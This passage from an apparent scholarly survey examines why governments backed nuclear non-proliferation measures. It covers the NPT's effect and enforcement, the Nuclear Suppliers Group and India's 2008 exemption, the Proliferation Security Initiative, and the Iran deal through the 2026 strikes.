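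A larger weakness is that none of Verdier's measures of insecurity or superpower protection was statistically significant when he did not treat the Rio Pact countries separately. He has no firm explanation for why these countries joined late despite American protection. One possibility is that many of them saw less need for another treaty because they already had a regional one against nuclear weapons, signed in 1967.

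With that caution, the results suggest that many states hesitated because of a particular rival rather than nuclear weapons in general, and that protection made it easier for them to join. States did not join faster as total membership grew, which counts against the idea that they joined to conform. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li (2008) studied a similar decision, whether to ratify regional treaties banning nuclear weapons, and also found only limited support for norms or reputation as reasons.

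The test cannot show what the superpowers wanted, because Verdier's theory assumes that they acted as one and valued every state's renunciation of nuclear weapons equally. That is close to assuming that they feared the spread of nuclear weapons in general. The theory leaves out the possibility that Moscow cared far more about West Germany than about Peru.

### Did membership make a difference?

Most states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had never wanted nuclear weapons, which makes the treaty's effect hard to measure. According to Craig and colleagues, only two of the 28 states that joined between 1980 and 1989, Egypt and Spain, had ever been suspected of seeking them.

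Suppose 90 of 100 states have no interest in a bomb and 10 want one. 85 of the uninterested states join the treaty, but only 2 of the interested ones do, and membership changes nobody's behavior. Then 2 percent of the 87 members will seek a bomb, compared with 62 percent of the 13 non-members. The treaty would look very effective even though it had not changed what any state did.

Researchers have tried to correct for this, with mixed success. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that thirteen statistical studies reached varying results, and it questions whether statistics can settle the matter. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compiled the list of studies, concluded in their own 2016 work that membership does reduce proliferation. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, they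 reason that the treaty gives governments better information about each other, so cheating has worse consequences, and that domestic politics helps hold governments to their promises. The same article notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, counts nine states that sought nuclear weapons while they were members of the treaty. Members are supposed to have a safeguards agreement, which provides for inspections, in force within 18 months, but the average delay was nearly ten years. In 1995, only 55 percent of members had a comprehensive agreement.

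This debate is about the treaty's effect, not why governments wanted it. A treaty that its sponsors meant for one country could still have restrained many others.

### Whom did governments punish?

Enforcement is better evidence of the leaders' motives, because governments choose whom to punish. Coe and Vaynman collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or broke its rules, and found support for their theory of superpower collusion. Nuti accepted that they had documented plenty of cooperation, including cases in which both superpowers declined to help a state that wanted the bomb. But he thought they had taken the cases out of their historical context, which makes it harder to explain why each superpower sometimes ignored a program or changed its attitude toward a country.

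Cooperation between enemies is hard to explain if each cared only about weakening the other, but several other motives could explain it. Both may have feared the spread of nuclear weapons or wanted to control their allies. Or each may have helped stop the country the other feared most, much as Harriman had proposed in 1963 for China and West Germany.

Kaplow tested enforcement more broadly, using roughly 30,000 observations from 1957 to 2001. Each observation covers one year and pairs a state that had nuclear weapons or was trying to build them with another state that might have punished it. He recorded whether the other state threatened or imposed sanctions to deny the target strategic materials, which happened in about 0.6 percent of observations. He also recorded whether it attacked the target's nuclear facilities or considered doing so, which happened in about 0.1 percent.

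His estimates imply that if two states were already in conflict, the odds that one attacked the other or considered doing so were roughly 70 to 100 times as high as for other pairs, and the odds of sanctions were about three times as high. States that voted alike at the United Nations were less likely to punish each other in either way.

Two other findings are consistent with concern for the non-proliferation rule itself. Among states with nuclear weapons or weapons programs, the odds of sanctions were four to eight times as high for NPT members as for non-members. Governments therefore seem to have objected to broken promises as well as to hostile states. Sanctions were also more likely when both states were democracies, so governments did not sanction only their political opponents, though this may be because democracies are better placed to use trade sanctions.

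The data cover every possible enforcer, not just the coalition's leaders, and include only 15 pairs in which anyone considered or carried out an attack. When Kaplow looked only at attacks that were carried out, he found no significant results for the treaty measures he was studying, probably because there were too few cases.

The record of sanctions also leaves out states that never started a nuclear program, though the threat of sanctions may work best on them. As the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book explains, leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to pursue a bomb. Allies that depend on American trade and protection have the most to lose, so counting only the sanctions imposed probably understates the pressure on them.

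### Friends, enemies and exceptions

Gavin argues most strongly that Washington treated friends and enemies alike. In his account, the United States has followed "strategies of inhibition" since the beginning of the nuclear age, trying to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons and to limit the consequences when it failed. It used tools including treaties, alliances, guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. He thinks Washington acted out of self-interest, because it wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action, which any new nuclear state might restrict. His explanation therefore combines fear of nuclear spread in general with a motive close to controlling allies.

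The contributors to the Maddux and Macdonald forum accepted much of this. Brands thought there was a compelling case that the effort had been integral to American policy for decades. He was less sure how it had worked in countries such as West Germany and South Korea, where American troops may have mattered more than the promise of protection.

Roehrlich warned that scholars and officials may exaggerate American consistency when it is politically useful. When the Johnson administration was seeking the NPT, it claimed in background papers that every administration since the Second World War had tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The papers left out Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, which scholars often blame for helping the weapons spread. Macdonald argued that if sharing weapons with allies counts as inhibition, along with sanctions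 and treaties, it is difficult to say which policies would not count.

Nuti raised the most serious objection. He thought Gavin had put too much emphasis on continuity and too little on the exceptions, which are harder to explain. In Nuti's view, both superpowers opposed the spread of nuclear weapons mainly when they had nothing more urgent to worry about.

Israel is one of the hard cases. By 1969 American officials had concluded that it had a nuclear weapon. The United States was selling Israel F-4 fighters and could have demanded that it sign the NPT in return, but did not. That September President Nixon and Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, reached a private understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons and Washington would stop pressing it to sign. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had argued that summer that "public knowledge is almost as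 dangerous as possession itself". He and his staff feared that Arab states would seek a Soviet nuclear guarantee or eventually weapons of their own.

In an article the forum also reviewed, Or Rabinowitz and Miller see this understanding as another form of non-proliferation policy. When the United States could not stop a friendly state from acquiring the bomb, it tried to keep the bomb hidden so that others would not follow. Kissinger's reasoning supports this view. But he also wrote that the United States could not control Israel's program and might not want to try, which suggests that the bomb itself troubled him less than its consequences.

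Pakistan is a clearer exception because American policy changed with the Cold War. The Carter administration cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's nuclear program. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. According to Verdier, the United States then maintained full military aid until 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. The Reagan administration still had some objections to the program and asked Pakistan not to test, but the need to fight the Soviet Union determined how far it would act on them.

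Moscow behaved in much the same way. It stayed silent about India's test and, after its relations with Pakistan deteriorated over Afghanistan, was willing to tolerate a possible Indian attack on Pakistani nuclear facilities.

Gavin is right that the United States seldom welcomed nuclear weapons in friendly states after the mid-1960s. If it had worried only about its enemies, it would have had no reason to bargain with Israel and Pakistan over nuclear testing. Nuti is more convincing about American priorities, since the United States repeatedly set aside its objections when it needed a partner against the Soviet Union. If he is right, American enforcement should have become stricter after the Soviet Union collapsed.

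### The extension of 1995

American interest in the NPT grew around the time the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Craig and colleagues found that the National Security Strategy, the White House's statement of its foreign policy aims, referred to the spread of nuclear and similar weapons three times in 41 pages in January 1987 and 31 times in 34 pages in 1991. American delegations to the treaty's first three review conferences had 12 to 25 people. In 1995, when members had to decide how long the treaty would last, Vice President Al Gore led a delegation of 58.

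During the 1990s, 51 states joined the treaty, some of them newly independent. They included China and France, which had long rejected the treaty, and South Africa, which had dismantled its own nuclear weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined as non-nuclear-weapon states and gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales said his country joined partly because of strong American pressure and because only one dominant power remained. During the Cold War, a state could resist one superpower by threatening to turn to the other. Craig and colleagues argue that this option had disappeared, so Washington no longer had a reason to be lenient with useful friends.

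The United States wanted the members to extend the NPT permanently and without conditions. Many disagreed, because the vote was their best chance to demand disarmament. Indonesia proposed renewals every 25 years, and Venezuela wanted an extension of only five years. An extension also needed the support of a majority of all members, and only 84 of 140 had attended the previous conference. American officials therefore proposed moving the meeting from Geneva to New York, where more small countries had diplomats. They expected most of the absentees to support the United States.

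They also pressed the opponents one at a time. President Clinton sent firm messages to Egypt and Mexico. Just before the conference, Secretary of State Warren Christopher pointed out that an American-led aid package had saved Mexico's economy from collapse. On May 11, 1995, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely by consensus. In return, the critics got three concessions that did not oblige the nuclear states to disarm: more frequent reviews of the treaty, a list of disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

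Craig and colleagues think the United States wanted to protect its own dominance in this campaign, because nuclear weapons were the only way a weaker state could resist American conventional forces. They do not think a belief that non-proliferation benefits everyone explains it. If the United States had simply wanted to save the treaty, they argue, it could easily have won over the majority by promising more firmly to disarm.

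Their explanation is plausible, but the refusal to disarm is weak evidence for it. A government can sincerely fear new nuclear states and still want to keep its own weapons. Aiken's original plan also did not require disarmament. The two motives are hard to separate in this case, because a country that intervenes all over the world has reason to fear a new nuclear state almost anywhere.

The campaign to extend the treaty is stronger evidence against the idea that American policy had been mainly a way to weaken the Soviet Union. Russia supported the extension, and the United States worked harder for the treaty after the Soviet Union collapsed. Some American officials had new opponents in mind, such as Iraq, whose secret nuclear program inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. But the United States also put more pressure on countries it had treated leniently during the Cold War, including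 Argentina and Brazil, and it had stopped military aid to Pakistan.

Israel remained an exception. Arab governments had demanded the Middle East resolution to pressure it, but Israel was not a member of the treaty and the resolution did not bind it. The Soviet threat had ended several years earlier, so it cannot have been the only reason for American leniency toward Israel.

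## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device underground and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. International inspectors had no access to the reactor, partly because Canada had agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. Within a year, seven exporters of nuclear technology were meeting secretly in London to write common rules for their sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members. In 2008 the group exempted India from its most important rule, which requires most buyers to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

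### A gap that officials already knew about

The NPT bars its members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). From 1971, a committee of exporters under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, worked out which goods the rule covered. Its "trigger list" left out the technology for enriching uranium and for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). France, a major exporter outside the treaty, did not belong to the committee.

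American officials were trying to close this gap before India's test. The National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (March 25, 1974) proposed talks with other suppliers about enrichment and reprocessing. India's search for a power reactor had already prompted the United States to first convene a group of Western suppliers in the 1960s, according to Stewart's *Finally a functional regime* (2025). France insisted on judging each sale separately, and the group never agreed on common controls.

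India's test made the problem urgent, although American officials had worried about an Indian bomb since the 1960s and the White House reacted mildly in public. The historian William Burr published the internal record in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). In June Secretary of State Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy". Sharp asked what they should tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy, and Kissinger seems to have had no answer. Although he had been dismissive of the NPT under Nixon, in August he approved an approach to the other suppliers, arguing that any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States. He said those countries should share the work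 so that Americans did not go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote".

His staff's reasons were mostly general. In a paper for him in July, they warned that the unrestrained spread of nuclear weapons would make nuclear war more likely, that new nuclear states would feel more independent and American influence would shrink, and that even "subnational groups" might threaten the United States. In February 1975 Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, gave President Ford a list of countries that might be next: South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya (quoted by Nicholas Miller in Maddux, Lüscher and colleagues, 2019, *Forum on "Aspects of the Global Nuclear Order in the 1970s"*). Several of these were American allies or partners, and India was not on the list because it had already tested. India's test prompted the new export rules, but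 they were meant for the countries that might copy it, since they could do little about a reactor that India had been running for years.

### Sellers who feared each other

Those countries had more suppliers to choose from than India had in the 1950s. The oil shock of 1973 made nuclear power attractive, and France and West Germany were taking business from the Americans. France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 percent in the late 1960s to 18 percent in the late 1970s, and West Germany's rose from 7.5 to 20 percent (Sarkar 2019, *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*).

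France and West Germany both offered the most sensitive technology as well as reactors. France arranged to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. In mid-1975, weeks after ratifying the NPT, West Germany signed a very large contract with Brazil that included enrichment and reprocessing. The French industry had outgrown its home market, and West German companies faced mass protests at their building sites. Some French Gaullists also thought that more nuclear states would weaken the superpowers and give France more freedom to act. The United States had made matters worse in July 1974, when its Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium for foreign reactors. European governments concluded that they needed their own enrichment plants, which they could then sell abroad.

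An exporter that demanded strict inspections risked losing orders to one that did not. In a hypothetical example, two countries compete for orders worth 10, and each values having its own exports inspected at 1. If both demand inspections, each expects 5 in orders plus 1 for inspections, a total of 6. If only one drops the demand, customers prefer it, so it gets 8 while the strict seller gets 2 plus 1, a total of 3. The strict seller would then do better to drop the demand too, leaving each with 5. A rule requiring both to demand inspections would give each 6 instead, so both would benefit from it even though neither cares very much about inspections.

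In its March 1974 report, the American committee warned that suppliers might ignore the Zangger Committee's list if they thought France would undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards. An American study that December raised the concern that customers would turn to less demanding sellers as the United States lost its dominance. The French and West Germans, however, suspected that Washington wanted strict controls to win back the sales it was losing. French officials told the British that they were willing to harmonize rules so that no supplier could gain a commercial advantage from lax ones, but they did not want to go much further.

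Commercial competition therefore complicates the test of motives, because a seller can want a rule that applies to every customer without fearing the spread of nuclear weapons. Gheorghe, a political scientist, argues that competition in the nuclear market is the key to why the weapons spread or fail to spread. Competition explains the French and German positions better than the American one. The United States pressed South Korea, its own ally, to give up a French plant and spent years trying to stop the sales to Pakistan and Brazil, which a government interested only in market share would not have done. Sarkar finds that Washington got more from Paris, where it had bargains to offer and President Giscard d'Estaing wanted stricter controls, than from Bonn, where it had little to offer.

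### Bringing in Moscow and Paris

Kissinger chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. Moscow had few nuclear exports, but American officials assumed it should take part from the start because it had co-sponsored the NPT and was careful about what it sold. The State Department's memorandum *Talks on Reactor Safeguards and Related Matters with the Soviets* (1974) set out five draft rules for suppliers. Officials worried that Moscow would dislike being the only communist government in a group of American allies, so they planned to promise that Soviet allies could join later. By late December the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, but France had not replied.

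The Soviet reasons are hard to document because historians have seen few of the relevant Soviet records. The rules would burden Moscow little and would mostly restrain Western exporters, above all West Germany, whose nuclear ambitions had worried the Soviets throughout the NPT talks. Miller cites a 2018 article on the group's origins in which Isabelle Anstey found that officials in Bonn suspected the United States and the Soviet Union of colluding to restrict German exports, though their suspicion does not prove it. Stewart found that by 1977 West Germany and the Soviet Union were both among the governments that wanted the group to keep meeting, which would be odd if Bonn still saw it mainly as superpower collusion.

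France mattered more, because the West Germans and probably the Japanese would not join without it. French officials feared looking like members of a "cartel" of rich nuclear states. Kissinger won them over in April 1975 by accepting three conditions: the group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and its meetings would stay confidential. The second condition exempted the sales to Pakistan and Brazil that had alarmed Washington, so American diplomats had to oppose them separately.

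### How the guidelines work

The suppliers agreed on their guidelines in November 1975. When a company in a member country wants to export a reactor part, its government checks whether the part is on the trigger list, which the group adapted from the Zangger Committee's list and extended to enrichment and reprocessing technology. The government should allow the sale of a listed part only if the buyer's government promises not to use it for any nuclear explosive, accepts IAEA safeguards on it, guards it against theft and agrees to conditions on passing it to anyone else. For enrichment and reprocessing plants, suppliers promised only "restraint". The guidelines are not a treaty. Each government applies them through its own export laws, and no one can punish a member that ignores them.

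The suppliers could not agree on how much of a buyer's nuclear program inspectors should see. Canada, whose reactor India had used, wanted "full-scope" safeguards, under which a country must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection before it can buy anything on the list. France would accept inspections only of the exported items and of what the buyer made with them. Under the French approach, a country could buy an inspected reactor while making bomb material in an uninspected one. The French called full-scope safeguards "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that had refused the treaty, as France had. Kissinger would not risk losing France over the issue.

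Developing countries objected even to the weaker version. Iran, Brazil and Yugoslavia argued that the suppliers were violating the NPT's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. The members published the guidelines in 1978, partly to answer the charge that they were a secret cartel. By then France opposed further meetings, and the Carter administration had turned to a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. The group did not meet again until 1991.

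Pakistan took advantage of the gap by buying inverters, which the trigger list did not cover. These electrical devices have ordinary industrial uses but can also run the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Britain knew of the purchases as early as 1976, but it approached other manufacturing countries one by one instead of reviving the group. According to the British records that Stewart used, one reason was that Britain was reluctant to involve the Soviet Union, because its main concern in Pakistan was to keep the country from moving closer to the Soviets. The two sides of the Cold War found it easier to agree on a general rule than to act together on a particular case.

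The discovery of Iraq's secret program brought the suppliers back together. They agreed to control "dual-use" goods such as inverters, and in 1992, as France was joining the NPT, they adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of new sales. This rule, adopted eighteen years after India's test, would have prevented the Canadian sale. Nuclear-weapon states were exempt, but India had tested too late to count as one under the NPT, so it would have had to let inspectors into its weapons plants to buy reactors or fuel.

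### The exemption of 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would resume civilian nuclear trade with India. Congress changed American law to permit this, but other countries could not sell to India unless the NSG changed its rule too. The Bush administration argued that India would never give up its weapons, had not passed its technology to others and needed nuclear power for its growing economy. Under the plan India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, which the administration called a gain for non-proliferation. Critics answered that imported fuel would let India use its own scarce uranium for bombs, and that the other eight reactors would remain closed to inspectors.

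China was part of the administration's reasoning, although officials seldom said so when they defended the deal. Condoleezza Rice, who became secretary of state in 2005, had written in *Foreign Affairs* in 2000 that India figured in China's calculations and should figure in America's. In March 2005 American officials told reporters that they wanted to help India become a major world power and understood the military implications. These statements show that the administration wanted a stronger India and that some of its members saw India as a counterweight to China, but not how much this mattered compared with energy, trade or the wish to end an old quarrel. Most of the internal record is still secret, so historians cannot yet check the public case against private memoranda as they have for the 1960s.

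When the group's 45 members met in Vienna in September 2008, several small countries resisted the exemption for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. They wanted the exemption to end if India tested again and to exclude sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. On September 5 India reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on testing and promised to follow the group's export rules. According to Dawn's *No agreement at NSG over US-India N-deal*, members welcomed the pledge but some thought it did not go far enough. China also voiced doubts. On September 6 all 45 members agreed to the exemption.

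Any one member could have blocked the Indian deal. France had demanded the consensus rule in 1975 so that the others could not isolate it, and the rule worked because they needed France. The deal did not depend on Austria or Ireland in the same way, and a small government that used its veto alone would have had to justify itself to Washington and New Delhi. As critics gave way, the remaining ones became more exposed. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, says that the United States "arm-twisted" other members. Pakistan had an interest in describing it that way, but American leaders did lobby the holdouts hard.

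The *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows members to sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for peaceful use, but trigger-list items can go only to civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. India's other facilities can stay closed to inspectors. For India alone, the group went back to the kind of safeguards that France had wanted in 1975. The critics got a clause providing for consultation if a member thinks circumstances require it, but no automatic end to trade after a nuclear test.

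India's exemption does not prove that the group's founders had been insincere. A different generation of officials granted it, and a government can oppose new nuclear states while trading with one it can no longer stop. But Israel and Pakistan also had nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and neither received an exemption. Rivalry is not needed to explain Pakistan's exclusion, because A. Q. Khan, who had led its enrichment program, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Israel had no such scandal and was a closer American partner than India, so friendship with the United States was evidently not enough. Unlike Israel, India had a vast market for electricity and a disputed border with China.

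American companies never gained much from India's nuclear market. In ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026), Maria Korsnick, the head of the American nuclear industry's trade association, lamented that twenty years had passed since her industry's first trade mission. A 2010 Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents, which kept foreign companies away. Washington still backed India's membership of the group, which suggests that reactor sales were not its main reason. The most likely alternative is that it wanted to balance China, though American support could also have continued after its original purpose no longer applied.

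The United States still strengthened the general rule in 2011, when it led the group in tightening the conditions for enrichment and reprocessing sales. The new conditions included NPT membership, which in effect took back part of what India had gained. In July 2026, however, the United States signed an agreement that could let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium to 20 percent without accepting the IAEA's stronger inspections. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) calls this a reversal of the 2011 policy. The Saudi crown prince had said that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did, so the United States was offering lenient terms to a friendly state that might become a new nuclear power. The agreement is harder to reconcile with a fear of general spread than the Indian exemption was, because India already had nuclear weapons.

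### China and India's membership bid

The exemption let India buy from the group's members but gave it no say in the rules. India applied for membership in 2016. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute, it wanted both standing and advanced technology. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported that the members met in Seoul that June and agreed only to keep discussing states outside the NPT. They reached no decision in 2017 either.

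China has been the main obstacle to India's membership. It wants India to sign the NPT first, which India could do only by giving up its weapons. ThePrint's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that American officials have said India meets all the qualifications and only China's veto keeps it out. The News International lists Switzerland and Austria among the other governments that resisted in 2016. Neither country had a rivalry with India, so a government could clearly object on principle.

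China's conduct makes principle a weak explanation for its position. After joining the group in 2004, it agreed to sell Pakistan two more power reactors, although Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards either. China said an older contract covered the sale, and the group's 1992 rule does allow members to honor existing contracts. Pakistan also applied for membership in 2016. If India joined alone, it could use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out indefinitely. China's demand that all states outside the treaty meet one standard therefore protects Pakistan as well as the group's rules, and without Chinese records it is hard to say which matters more to Beijing.

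India's situation has changed little since. A December 2025 law opened its nuclear industry to private companies and eased the liability rules, and the EurAsian Times asked whether this would be enough to get India into the group. The law does not address China's objection, which concerns the NPT. In June 2026 Slovakia restated its "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The group marked its fiftieth anniversary in Buenos Aires that October. According to VOA's *일본, 핵공급국그룹 총회서 북한 핵·미사일 문제 제기*, the group's 48 members promised to keep operating by consensus, so China kept its veto and India remained outside.

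## Coalitions against the North Korean and Iranian programs

Export controls do little to stop a government that buys in secret or makes its own equipment. By 2002 the United States believed that North Korea and Iran were doing this, and it organized coalitions clearly aimed at them. But the target alone does not show why a government joined, since it may single out Iran because it is hostile to Iran or because Iran happens to be the country closest to a bomb.

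### The So San and the Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 a Spanish frigate, acting on American intelligence, stopped the cargo ship *So San* in the Arabian Sea. The ship flew no flag, so the Spanish could lawfully board it. They found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under bags of cement. Yemen said it had bought them. No treaty prohibited the sale, and the United States let the ship continue.

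Huisken, in the Nautilus Institute's *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, thinks the choice of ship was probably deliberate. Two months earlier, American officials had confronted North Korea in Pyongyang about enriching uranium. The interception showed that intelligence agencies could identify such cargoes in time and that navies could stop them, but could do little afterward.

President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. Its other ten founders were Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain, all American allies. That September the founders published a set of nonbinding principles, and any state can join the initiative by endorsing them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*, the principles call on states not to trade in weapons of mass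 destruction or related goods with countries "of proliferation concern", and to allow searches of their own ships and aircraft that come under suspicion.

They name no country either, and let the participants decide which states are of concern. John Bolton, the State Department official in charge of the initiative, was more direct in a late 2003 interview, saying that the United States was worried about rogue states and terrorists and was not trying to cover every state that held such weapons outside the treaties. That exempted India, Israel and Pakistan. The policy was selective but had more than one target. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American officials presented this as an early success for the initiative, although others said the operation had begun separately.

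More than 95 states had joined the Proliferation Security Initiative by May 2011, according to a working paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, and the total passed 100 within a few years. Russia and China both feared that the initiative could become a de facto blockade of North Korea. Russia joined anyway in 2004, but China never did. South Korea did not want to provoke the North and waited to join until the day after North Korea's second nuclear test in May 2009.

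In *Why is the proliferation security initiative a problematic solution?* (2016), Onderco and van Hooft examined why some countries with strong records against proliferation, and good reasons to stop the likely offenders, had hesitated to join the initiative. Drawing on alliance theory, they assumed that each government weighed its security against its autonomy and influence. They compared states with different attitudes to American dominance. Security mattered most to the United States, its supporters and states with nuclear capabilities, which favored the initiative. States that rejected it did so largely because they opposed American dominance. Governments that distrust Washington have more to fear from an informal arrangement, because it restrains its strongest member less than an international organization does.

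The comparison has a weakness, because a state's attitude to American power may itself depend on whether it needs American protection. It still suggests that many governments were judging the coalition's leader as much as the danger of proliferation. A later case supports this reading. In April 2018 Indonesia, which had stayed out of the PSI, detained the *Wise Honest*, a North Korean ship carrying 25,500 tons of coal in violation of UN sanctions. CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative* cites the case as evidence that notable interceptions have occurred outside the initiative. Indonesia was willing to act against North Korea under a Security Council resolution, but had not been willing to do so under an American-led pledge.

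The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* notes that successive administrations supported the initiative and worked to expand it. This continued support fits a fear of spreading weapons, but it fits rivalry with North Korea and Iran equally well, because both states remained hostile throughout.

### Why six powers could agree on Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. Iran said its program was peaceful, but the IAEA later concluded that Iran had run an organized weapons program until 2003.

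Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran first. The United States, Russia and China joined them in 2006, and by 2010 the Security Council had passed four resolutions imposing sanctions on Iran. Russia and China voted for all four after weakening the drafts. For example, they protected Russia's work on the Bushehr power plant and kept Iran's oil exports out of the UN sanctions.

Neither Russia nor China was hostile to Tehran, so hostility cannot explain those votes. Their internal records remain closed, but their conduct suggests several aims. Russia did not want a new nuclear state to its south, but it wanted to keep selling Iran reactors and arms. China needed oil from the Gulf and feared a war there. Both could expect that Israel or the United States might attack if diplomacy failed. They also had a reason that Petrovics emphasizes, which is that each new nuclear state reduces the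 value of their privileges under the NPT.

The United States also made concessions to Russia and China in return for their cooperation. In May 2010, shortly before the toughest UN resolution, it lifted sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter. In 2012 it exempted China from penalties on buyers of Iranian oil after China reduced its purchases. The United States itself wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb without a war, and it worried that Saudi Arabia and others would seek one too.

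The CNA study of three episodes between 1955 and 1966 helps explain how rivals could cooperate against Iran's nuclear program. It concludes that great powers cooperate on nuclear risks more readily when none expects to gain an advantage over the others, when leaders think far ahead and when cheating is hard to hide. A non-nuclear Iran gave none of the three powers an obvious advantage over the other two. The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, then made Iranian cheating much harder to hide.

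Under the deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and kept no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also accepted wider inspections. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. In return, the other parties lifted or suspended their nuclear sanctions. The main limits were set to last 10 to 15 years.

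The negotiators also found a way around the veto, which had divided Washington and Moscow since the Baruch Plan. Any party to the deal could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking it. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned. By accepting this procedure, known as snapback, Russia and China gave up in advance their power to veto the return of sanctions.

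The six powers still wanted different things. In the last days of the talks, Russia and China pressed for an end to the UN arms embargo on Iran, and the United States resisted. They agreed to end it after five years. Each power could support the deal for its own reasons, as long as it preferred the deal to a nuclear Iran or a war.

### How the coalition broke

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. He restored American sanctions, including penalties on foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

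At first the split isolated the United States. When it tried to use snapback against Iran in August 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members replied that a country that had left the deal could not invoke snapback. Britain, France and Germany were on the same side as Russia and China.

Petrovics writes that Russian cooperation began to falter after the American withdrawal and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia came to rely on arms from Iran and North Korea, so weakening either supplier would have hurt it in a war against a country that the West was arming. This removed one of the conditions CNA identifies for cooperation. China signed a 25-year cooperation plan with Iran in 2021, and its imports of Iranian oil more than doubled from their pre-2020 level.

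The American withdrawal and the war in Ukraine help explain different changes in Chinese and Russian policy. China was already calling for relief from the sanctions on North Korea in 2018, which the war in Ukraine cannot explain. Russia had voted for every round of those sanctions from 2006 to 2017, and the American withdrawal cannot explain why it went from defending a deal with Iran to sharing technology with North Korea.

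In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States also bombed three of them. On August 28 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback. The resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four votes, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Snapback worked as designed, because Russia and China could not stop it. But both countries declared the restored sanctions void, and no procedure could make them enforce the sanctions.

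### The war of 2026

After the 2025 war, Iran let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit its undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. The agency estimated that Iran had 972 pounds (441 kilograms) of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. On February 27, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), the IAEA told its members that it could no longer say where the stockpile was or how large it was.

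American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva the day before without reaching a deal. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, then announced what he called a breakthrough. He said Iran had agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium and to reduce its existing stock as far as possible, and that the remaining issues could be solved within three months, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported. The United States was demanding an end to all enrichment. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Tehran and other cities. The strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala.

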